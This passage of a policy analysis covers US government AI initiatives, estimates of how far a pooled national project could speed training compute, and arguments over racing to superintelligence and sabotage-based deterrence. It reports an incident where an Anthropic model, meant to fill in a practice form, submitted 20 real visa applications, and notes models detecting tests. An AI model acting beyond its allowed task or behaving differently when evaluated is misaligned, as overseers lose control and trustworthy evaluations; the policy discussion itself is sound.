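In its first year, the mission has mostly done preparatory work. The department has unveiled its platform and made hundreds of datasets usable by AI, though Gil says a huge amount of that work remains. Ten laboratories have contributed to "Genesis Agent Skills", free software that gives AI coding tools specialised scientific guidance, as *DOE Introduces Advanced Coding Assistants to Accelerate Scientific Research* describes. The mission can't yet point to a scientific breakthrough on the scale Trump promised, but it is far too early to call it a failure, since most of its projects had been running for only a few months and Gil calls it "a decade-long endeavor".

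The Genesis Mission covers much of what Chessen and Martell wanted, including shared data, civilian uses and training for young scientists. It omits the safety research and diplomacy with China that they also wanted, and does little to help ordinary businesses adopt AI.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The government dealt with the safety of frontier models separately, mostly by asking companies to take responsibility for it. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document containing voluntary promises of monitoring and outside audits.

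The accord's wording is more specific in places than its critics acknowledge. In the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), companies commit to making sure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is clearly a response to the summer's incidents. The signatories also accept that it "may make sense" to turn the commitments into law as the technology develops. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord appoints no common auditor. The companies will meet to agree on standards themselves.

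In June Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, interprets the accord as a move away from such checks and towards what the president called "self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

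Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it sets no penalty for breaking it. It may still have some legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers and might do so if a company publicly promised an independent audit and never had one. However, a company could keep every promise in the accord and still release a dangerous model.

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a committee with a 120-day term. He had said he would model it on the Space Force, but the Space Force is an armed service with its own budget that Congress created in 2019. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the committee with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the government's head of personnel and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. It "will not function as an AI research laboratory", according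 to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*.

Trump told the Force to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. At its first meeting, on 15 October, it set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and began a study of risks, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Clayton and the national cyber director also took charge of ensuring that companies carry out the accord. The Force's report should reach Trump in about February 2027. Its subjects include standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible harm from too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

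The Force faced an early test in October, when Anthropic disclosed that a model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form had found the real one on the State Department's website. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, none of which the department processed. The Force announced that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and assigned Michael to design a reporting system. On 16 October three federal agencies published voluntary advice on preparing for incidents during training.

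Clayton holds developers responsible for what their agents do. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI that hacks websites, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He is considering mandatory reporting, so that the government would no longer depend on companies volunteering information about their failures. But his choice of Michael, who was on the Pentagon's side in its dispute with Anthropic, might make companies hesitate to describe those failures candidly, because they could be reporting to an official who was also bargaining with them over contracts. A reporting office outside the Pentagon would avoid this conflict.

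The Justice Department has since formed its own task force, announced on 5 November. It will coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving AI and deal with Clayton's group on the department's behalf, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Its stated targets are foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that use AI for fraud and other crimes. It will also advise on legislation that promotes AI "without burdensome regulation".

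### How much of a national project this is

The five questions about goal, ownership, compulsion, secrecy and exclusion separate these efforts quite clearly.

| | Apollo model | Warp Speed for AI | Genesis Mission | Accord and Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | AGI, and wide use of AI | An automated AI researcher | AI tools for science | Safer conduct by companies, and an American lead |
| Ownership | Left open | Left open | Teams keep inventions, government may use them | Companies keep their models |
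| Compulsion | None proposed | None proposed | None for companies | None in the accord, but mandatory reporting under study |
| Secrecy | Open research, guarded models | Protection from spies, managed disclosure | Mixed, with protected data and weapons work | Public commitments, with audit reports going to company boards |
| Exclusion | Competition with China, softened by diplomacy | Hostile states out, allies in | Vetting and export controls, but some foreign partners | Only six companies signed |

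The Genesis Mission is a national project, since a government started it, directs it and pays for much of it, but its purpose is not to build advanced AI. The order allows for "large-scale model training", so the department could in principle use the platform to develop a general-purpose model. That would take far more computing power than the department has asked for, and probably a budget that Congress has shown no wish to provide. To meet Berg and Ho's definition, the government would also have to pool the companies' computing resources on a huge scale, whereas it now accepts donations.

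The Energy Department, the Force and the AI companies each have part of what Aschenbrenner's Project would need. The Energy Department has laboratories, supercomputers and scientists with security clearances, but no mandate to build AGI. The Force brings together officials responsible for intelligence, defence technology and consumer protection, but it has no laboratory. The companies have the frontier models. Trump could give the Energy Department a new goal by executive order, and he could extend the Force's term, but neither step would give him the companies' model weights or the money for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

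## How much a national project could speed up AI

The Genesis Mission has neither the companies' computers nor a budget on the Manhattan Project's scale. Berg and Ho estimate what a government project with both could do if it spent the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or NASA did at its peak. They assume funding and political support so they can focus on physical limits, and they neither recommend nor predict such a project. They conclude that by the end of 2027 it could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 500 times Grok 3's training compute and nearly 10,000 times GPT-4's.

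### From $244 billion a year to one training run

Berg and Ho start with the larger of their two budgets, $244 billion a year for three years, and convert it into a training run lasting 100 days:

1. They set aside 20 per cent for other costs, which leaves $586 billion for hardware.
2. A dollar of hardware performs 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second in the first year, and they expect this to improve by 30 per cent a year. Three years of purchases would together perform 1.7 × 10²² operations a second.
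3. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so at full speed the hardware would perform 1.5 × 10²⁹ operations.
4. Chips in a real training run do far less arithmetic than their theoretical maximum. At 40 per cent utilisation, the total falls to 5.9 × 10²⁸.
5. Chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If the project trains with 8-bit numbers, the total doubles to 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

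In one line:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The arithmetic is correct, but the resulting training run would use about 5,700 times GPT-4's training compute, not the 10,000 times stated at this point in the source. That figure also depends on using NASA's share of GDP. At 0.4 per cent, the share for both the Manhattan Project and Apollo alone, the run would be half as large.

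The dates are a bigger problem, because a 100-day run that ends in December 2027 has to start in September, before the project could install the last of the chips bought in its third year. All the hardware bought that year supplies 42 per cent of the computing power, because it is the most efficient. Without it, the run would shrink to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Berg and Ho check their estimate by forecasting how many AI chips the United States would have without a national project. They project Nvidia's revenue, multiply it by the American share of the world's AI compute, and arrive at the equivalent of 27 million H100s. (The H100 is an Nvidia data centre chip that analysts use as a unit for comparing others.) They say these chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. With the same 40 per cent utilisation and 8-bit numbers as before, the figure should be 1.9 × 10²⁹. Reaching 3 × 10²⁹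 would take 64 per cent utilisation. The error matters little, since the corrected figure is almost exactly their headline estimate of 2 × 10²⁹.

One estimate of the gain is around two years. If the compute used in the largest training run grew fourfold every year from Grok 3's level in early 2025, it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in about August 2029, so a project that reached that level in December 2027 would be 20 months ahead. With fivefold growth, the lead would be only a year.

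### The electricity estimate

Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, rather more than New York City uses on average. They assume that a server with eight H100s draws 10,200 watts, that cooling and other overheads add 10 per cent, and that new chips become 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year. They also list 40 per cent utilisation as an input, and the result depends heavily on it.

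| Assumption | Power for 27 million H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Current H100 servers, full power | 37.9 GW |
| Current H100 servers, 40% of full power | 15.1 GW |
| Fleet about twice as efficient, full power | 18.5 GW |
| Fleet about twice as efficient, 40% of full power | 7.4 GW |

A fleet bought mostly in 2026 and 2027 could well be twice as efficient as today's H100s. A chip at 40 per cent utilisation does 40 per cent of its maximum arithmetic. It spends much of its time moving data or waiting for it, but still draws a large part of its full power, so multiplying the power by 0.4 would give too low a figure. If the chips drew 70 per cent of their full power, the project would need about 13 gigawatts.

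Later estimates also suggest that 7.4 gigawatts is too low. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world's 15 million H100 equivalents needed more than 10 gigawatts, which implies at least 18 gigawatts for 27 million. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, which implies about 30 gigawatts for 27 million. Newer chips would lower both figures, but two more years of 40 per cent annual improvements in energy efficiency would only halve them.

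Berg and Ho thought electricity would not be much of an obstacle, partly because American companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. That would cover the original estimate of 7.4 gigawatts but less than half of the corrected figure of 18.5. They also considered expanding a planned site at Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania with power from nearby plants. At 18.5 gigawatts, the extra power would take about 10 per cent of Texas's generating capacity or 29 per cent of Pennsylvania's. Training across several sites could avoid much of this strain, and Berg and Ho deliberately chose a single site as the worst case. But they argued that even the worst case was manageable, which is doubtful with the corrected figure.

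### What pooling alone would add

The government could get much of the speed-up without buying any chips. Berg and Ho estimate in a footnote that putting existing compute under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, even if it devoted the same share as before to its biggest training run. Training compute is growing about fourfold a year, so this amounts to roughly a year's progress.

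Newer figures support a slightly smaller gain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of the five best-equipped American laboratories used at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100 equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta 1.00 million and xAI 0.62 million. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain because their parent companies also use chips for cloud customers, advertising and recommendations.

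| Who pools their compute | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | Multiple of OpenAI's compute | Time gained at fourfold annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five leading laboratories | 6.1 million | 3.5 | 11 months |
| Everyone in the United States | about 12 million | 7 | 17 months |

The second row is a rough calculation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100 equivalents were operating worldwide. Epoch AI also found that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025. OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operating AI compute, and the five laboratories together probably used less than half.

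A government that merged the laboratories would still have to secure the chips, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The government would have to take over the laboratories' rental contracts or bargain with these five companies. The chips would then be scattered over many data centres, and the government would have to connect them well enough to train one model.

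The chips are also already in use for other work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. In the previous year, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Berg and Ho's run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need all 27 million chips for 100 days, with none left for ChatGPT or anyone else's research. By the same method, OpenAI's own fleet at the end of 2025 could have performed 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, 30 times Grok 3's total, if the company had stopped doing everything else. So a good part of the 500-fold increase comes from giving one run nearly all the chips, which a company with customers would be unlikely to do. Doing so would be even harder now, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

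Pooling can also happen only once. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. A project that already held nearly all the American chips could grow only as fast as factories made new ones. Companies are already doing some of the pooling themselves, so the longer the government waits, the less it will gain from pooling chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. According to Epoch AI, the two leading laboratories will double their share of the world's compute in two and a half years if their compute keeps growing a third faster than the total.

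### Private companies have passed the Apollo budget

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to company guidance compiled in October in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Berg and Ho's three-year budget, set at NASA's peak share of the economy, totals $732 billion, about what the four companies plan to spend in 2026 alone.

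The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter. That is about seven times the Manhattan Project's cost of roughly $30 billion in recent dollars, or nearly six times the $36 billion figure in TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* (2026). The $24 billion that Hammond called pocket change would cover less than two weeks of that spending.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add Oracle and compare the companies' spending with American GDP:

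| | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% |
| All of NASA, peak year | 0.8% |
| Five technology companies, 2025 | 1.2% |
| Five technology companies, 2026 forecast | 2.4% |

The comparison somewhat overstates the companies' investment in AI in the United States, because they spend part of the money abroad and part on things such as warehouses. They spent $155 billion in 2022, before the AI boom. Even if none of that was for AI and they still spend the same amount on other things, the rest of the 2026 total is 1.9 per cent of GDP, more than twice NASA's peak.

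As a result, the United States may already have about as many chips as Berg and Ho expected at the end of 2027. Epoch AI expects growth in spending to raise the world's computing capacity two- to threefold a year. Starting from a world total of 16 million H100 equivalents and an American share of three-quarters, that growth would give the United States 24 to 36 million by the end of 2026. Private investors have paid for the hardware in Berg and Ho's scenario about a year early.

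In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that revenue from AI products could drive total AI investment above $1 trillion a year by 2027. Epoch AI expects investment to approach that rate in 2026, even though Congress has not appropriated the trillions he thought it would.

### What public money could still buy

An extra $244 billion a year would increase the four companies' combined spending by about a third. If all of it were spent on chips at current prices, it would bring compute forward by at most two and a half months, if compute is growing fourfold a year. In practice it would buy less, because more money would push prices up before factories could respond. The price of renting AI chips had already risen by about 30 per cent by May. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reported that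 Microsoft had spent less than expected, partly because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, and that its finance chief said in October that demand still exceeded supply.

The government could instead give the whole sum to one project. That would be nearly five times the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, so the project could probably outbid any single laboratory, and a DX rating would give its orders priority over theirs. Its extra chips would leave other developers with fewer, so the result would be similar to pooling but cost much more.

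A three-year national project that began in January 2027 would get better chips for its money than one that began in 2025, and by Berg and Ho's method it could afford a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. But it would finish buying chips at the end of 2029, a few months after companies would reach that size if their largest training runs grew fourfold a year. The government could still get far ahead of the trend, but only by taking over existing chips.

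Public money would matter more if private investment faltered. In their latest quarter, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). In a November survey, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of the big AI builders to announce a spending cut within six months. A government could then step in to keep compute growing, though $244 billion would replace only a third of what the four largest spend.

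Public money is probably best spent on projects that take too long for investors. Epoch AI argues that investors prefer to increase spending in stages, seeing what each stage earns before paying for the next. Every tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds roughly a year to the time between planning and results, so each stage takes longer than the last. A government could order power plants and chip factories before anyone knew whether the next generation of models would be profitable. If the models weren't profitable, taxpayers would bear the loss, much as they would have if vaccines had failed under Operation Warp Speed.

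### Construction, experiments and Taiwan

A larger budget alone cannot make construction much faster. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, but that a very large data centre takes one to three years, a large power plant two to three, and a new factory for the most advanced chips four to five. Some of these times can be shortened. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was more typical, and a government could waive permits and move the project to the front of the queue for turbines. Epoch AI accepts that an "AI Manhattan Project" might reduce the delays, but does not expect them to shrink enough to keep compute growth from slowing.

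Developers test a new training method on small models, then on larger ones, and fix problems before they risk an expensive run. Berg and Ho acknowledge that this process may partly explain why GPT-4.5 took OpenAI longer than expected. Going from Grok 3's training compute to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would require nearly three tenfold increases. If the project made them one at a time, with a 100-day run for each, training alone would take most of a year, and researchers would need more time between runs to diagnose failures. The project could skip a stage, but it would risk wasting several months of the country's AI compute on a failed run.

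A war over Taiwan might persuade the government to start a national project while also cutting off the project's chip supply. Most of the chips come from a single Taiwanese company, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In Berg and Ho's budget calculation, a project would have 58 per cent of its planned computing power if it lost its supply after two years, and 25 per cent if it lost it after one. Aschenbrenner thought it more important to have the data centres in the United States than the chip factories, and compared chip production abroad to "having uranium deposits abroad". That makes sense if the main fear is theft, but it leaves the project dependent on the chips delivered before a war starts. Pooling existing chips would then be almost the only way to train a much larger model, and the government would probably have the emergency powers and public support to pool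 them.

### More compute and more capability

Berg and Ho measure the speed-up in FLOP, but models also improve because researchers find better training methods and data. A project that trained a model in 2027 with the compute expected in 2029 would still use 2027 methods, so its two-year lead in compute would not put it two years ahead in AI.

Stanford's index reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (adjustable numbers) than Grok 4, achieved comparable results on several benchmarks. Stanford HAI attributes this to more careful selection and cleaning of its training data. A project with 500 times the compute could therefore gain much less than expected if it neglected everything else. The comparison doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering, because matching an existing model is usually easier and cheaper than building the first of its kind,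 and a few benchmarks cover only part of what a model can do.

Researchers also need compute for the experiments that help them find better methods. A pooled project could run far more experiments, or much larger ones, than any laboratory can today. To get that benefit, it would have to spread its chips over many experiments instead of using them for the single enormous run that Berg and Ho describe. Merging laboratories would also leave fewer independent teams deciding what to try, and it would carry the dangers of concentrating power.

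Nobody knows how much compute AGI would take. Aschenbrenner thought a cluster costing about $100 billion, or less, would "pretty likely" be enough. Chittum reports that Amazon alone expects to make about $220 billion in capital expenditures in 2026. If Aschenbrenner was right, companies can afford to build AGI without the government, and a national project would bring it forward by perhaps a year by pooling resources. If AGI needs a hundred times as much compute, even a project funded at NASA's peak share of GDP would cover only a small part of the cost.

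## The argument that a race to superintelligence defeats itself

A national project that pooled the country's AI chips might put the United States about a year ahead of where its companies would otherwise be. Whether that lead would make Americans safer depends partly on how other countries reacted. A month after the US-China commission called for a race to AGI, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argued that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose.

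Katzke and Futerman take two assumptions from the people who want to race. One is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage over all its rivals. The other is that states understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first. They don't try to prove either, but argue that anyone who holds both should expect a race to bring a high risk of war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. Someone who thinks AGI is more like electricity, as Ball does, can reject the argument at the start, but then has much less reason to race.

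### War, loss of control and power at home

Nuclear powers deter one another by threatening to retaliate. An advantage that worked against every rival would have to cancel that threat, so China or Russia would see a nearly finished American superintelligence as a danger to its own survival and would have to act before the Americans finished. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might attack data centres and chip factories with cyber weapons or conventional missiles, hoping to keep the war limited. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who fell behind regularly started fighting, though this is only weak evidence of what governments would do.

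A rival could instead steal the model weights. If its spies succeed, it keeps up and the American lead disappears. If they fail, it has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war, and they reject each:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then China would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
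- The United States might hide its progress. But a project of this size needs data centres, electricity and researchers that China could hardly fail to notice.
- China might think it could win, and so prefer racing to fighting. But then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

They dismiss the first possibility too quickly. An American could agree that Beijing isn't racing yet, as most of the public evidence suggests, and still want to finish before it starts. But announcing a huge national project as a race is probably the surest way to make Beijing join one.

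Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely humans are to lose control of a superintelligence, but they argue that the danger is greater if the racers are right that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If AI improved gradually, rivals would have time to catch up or intervene, and nobody would gain such an advantage. So a race is worth winning only if AI improves extremely fast, which would leave developers little time to check whether methods that controlled one model still work on a far more capable one. An AI that could defeat every foreign army could presumably also defeat the army of the state that built it. The point about speed applies directly to Aschenbrenner, who expects AI research to accelerate this quickly.

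Katzke and Futerman argue that even if the developers kept control of the AI, the few people in charge of it could overpower everyone else in the country, as Forethought also fears. They say this danger undermines the usual reason given for racing, which is to protect democracy from a Chinese victory. A government in a race would have to build its superintelligence quickly and secretly, so the public would have little chance to object.

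These dangers come one after another, so a state has to survive all three to win. If it had an 80 per cent chance of getting past each, it would have about a 51 per cent chance of getting past them all. Nobody knows the real figures, but a project could look fairly safe at every stage and still be about as likely to fail as to succeed.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

A supporter of racing could accept all this and still think a race inevitable, if each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story that RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) traces to work at RAND in the 1950s. In the story, the police hold two partners in crime. Each does better by betraying the other, although they would both be better off keeping silent than betraying each other. Katzke and Futerman think the race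 to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does too.

The two games differ by a small change in the payoffs. These tables show one state's payoff for each outcome, where higher numbers are better. The rival's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed. The numbers are illustrative.

**Trust dilemma**

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
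|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 1 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is the better choice when *p* is above 50 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is always worth one point more, so the state would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

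Katzke and Futerman choose much more lopsided payoffs: 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. (Their printed table reverses the payoffs for racing alone and restraint alone, but the intended order is clear from the text.) With these numbers, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival holds back is more than about 11 per cent. They conclude that governments could cooperate even with quite imperfect checks on one another.

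That conclusion depends heavily on the numbers. In general, restraint pays when

*p* > *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

where *a* is how much better mutual restraint is than racing alone, and *b* is how much better mutual racing is than restraint alone. Katzke and Futerman say that the trust a state needs falls as mutual restraint becomes more attractive relative to mutual racing. But *b* can rise without any change in that gap. If the payoff for restraint alone in the trust dilemma fell from 1 to −8, because a government dreaded Chinese domination, it would need to be 91 per cent sure of China instead of 50. A state that puts survival first, as they assume, might well feel this way. They could answer that mutual racing is nearly as bad as domination because it is likely to end in war or loss of control, which would keep *b* small.

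Which table applies depends on whether a state would be better off racing alone than holding back together with its rival. That depends on how likely the lone racer is to lose control of its AI, how likely its rival is to attack before the AI is finished, and whether the racer's own institutions would survive if it succeeded. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, an American government is about to finish a superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. The government considers a Chinese superintelligence just as bad as losing control, and sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the Americans stop, so it goes ahead. It would stop if it put the risk of losing control at 25 per cent, and experts disagree about that risk by far more than 15 points.

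The argument also depends on Katzke and Futerman's assumption that states want security and not supremacy. Yet they quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who hopes that democracies can use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". If an American government valued lasting superiority more than security alongside an equal, racing alone would be its best outcome and the prisoner's dilemma would be the right model. A Chinese official who read Amodei's essay might reasonably suspect that the prisoner's dilemma already applies.

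### Sabotage as a deterrent

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the AI data company Scale AI. Like Katzke and Futerman, they expected states to attack a rival's superintelligence project, but they thought the threat of attack could keep the peace.

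Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state has two reasons to fear a rival's project. The rival might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. In either case, other states have reason to disrupt the project. They could secretly spoil a training run or hack data centres. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, by Delaney, summarises the proposal as even including bombing the computers and power plants that the project needs. If every government expects such disruption, none will dare to bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

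A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state following MAIM mainly threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project before it is finished. But both doctrines require each side to remain vulnerable. A government that could fully protect its own AI project and still sabotage its rival's would have no reason to hold back.

A national project would be an unusually attractive target. Because its goal would be declared, a rival would know what the data centres were for. If the government gathered its best researchers and chips at a few secure sites, a rival could destroy most of the American lead by attacking those sites. Several companies with customers and scattered data centres might worry China too, but their purpose is less clear and no single attack would stop them all.

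Better security might even make an attack more violent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, treats deterrence as promising because, unlike a race, it would slow both sides down. But they warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, a dangerously unstable situation. The Harrises want a national project secure enough to keep out Chinese spies and saboteurs. If they succeeded, China would lose the options it could use without starting a war.

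### Detection, red lines and escalation

The most detailed criticism of MAIM is *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). David Abecassis, who wrote it, speaks for himself rather than for MIRI as a whole. He starts from what deterrence normally requires. A government must draw a red line that its rival has to cross to reach the outcome the government wants to prevent. It must be able to detect the crossing, and it must make a threat that the rival believes and fears enough to hold back.

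Hendrycks's example of a red line was thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human help. He expected this stage to last for months, long enough for a rival to notice and sabotage it. Abecassis replies that the stage might pass too quickly for that, and that even if it didn't, a government that waited for it would be waiting until almost the last moment. Developers may also approach the line in small steps, with each new model speeding up AI research a little more. No single step would seem to justify an attack, and it would be hard to say when the line had been crossed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) says that the early stages of AI improving itself are arguably already visible, because coding agents now do so much of the engineering.

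Drawing the line earlier, at an ability that would make automated research possible, doesn't help much. A company that trains a better programming model is also training a better AI researcher, whether it means to or not. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often improve a model's abilities after training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from outside. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage would let a government demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because the government needs inspections to tell whether a rival has crossed the red line, and it can't make the threat until it can tell.

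Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would stop a project. If someone corrupts a training run, the developer can go back to an earlier saved copy. The Stuxnet computer worm, the usual example of successful software sabotage, probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he knows of, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides continued, but more slowly. He admits this is a small sample.

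If sabotage only causes delay, it may not deter a government that hopes to win permanent security or fears that its rival will. The rival would then have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unconnected with AI, which would raise the risk of a wider war. *Against racing to AGI* also concludes that deterrence would probably slow AI without permanently stopping it. Delay could still be very valuable if alignment researchers used the time well, but this is less than Hendrycks and his co-authors promise.

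Abecassis would put the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. A rival could see and destroy these facilities. But this line would forbid advanced AI altogether instead of deterring the last step towards superintelligence, and American companies have already built many of the data centres it might rule out.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed MAIM in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and two of them have since proposed alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that governments should rely on mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI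 industry more resilient and learn to counter new AI weapons quickly. They say the strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it.

The rideout strategy avoids the worst problem with MAIM, because a country can become more resilient without knowing exactly how far its rival has got. But the strategy would fail if a lead in AI let one state overpower every other, however well the others had prepared.

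Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer the critics by predicting that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance. Their reply depends on that prediction, from which they conclude that governments will threaten sabotage anyway and that the useful question is whether governments can agree on measures to make the threats less dangerous.

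### Whether a rival would attack

Rendall and colleagues oppose a race, but they give good reasons to doubt that it would lead to a deliberate attack. Political leaders have never seen a superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. A cyberattack might not do enough damage, and a missile attack would mean striking a nuclear-armed country. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over activity that looks harmless. They cite Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's RAND working paper on preventive attack in support. Wildeford is similarly sceptical about MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

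Leaders might feel differently in a crisis. In 1962, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if its rival's best AIs were clearly improving themselves rapidly.

A race could also lead to war even if neither side set out to attack the other's AI. States under pressure might let AI make more military decisions, perhaps including nuclear ones. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system that partly automated retaliation, and a weaker state that was falling behind might want something similar. Governments can't measure a rival's AI as easily as they can count its missiles and aircraft, so both sides might enter a confrontation expecting to win. One of them might not know that the other had already hacked its systems. The race would also make the dispute over Taiwan even more dangerous because of the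 island's chip factories.

Some experts doubt that superintelligence could end nuclear deterrence. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. If he is right, a rival has much less reason to attack, but the United States also has much less reason to race. Even then, a government that doesn't believe him may fire its missiles sooner because it expects to lose them.

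These doubts weaken Katzke and Futerman's argument about war, which assumes that governments understand superintelligence, but they don't reduce the risk of losing control. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders who think superintelligence is fantasy are less likely to bomb a rival's data centre, but also less likely to take precautions with their own. Frontier models can now often detect when they are being tested, so a government in a hurry could easily get a false sense of security. A country could also lose the race, even if it started it.

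### When restraint pays

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, try to calculate how bad a loss of control would have to be before a selfish state preferred restraint. In their model two states each choose to race or to pause for safety, and one of them eventually wins:

- Winning safely is worth 1.
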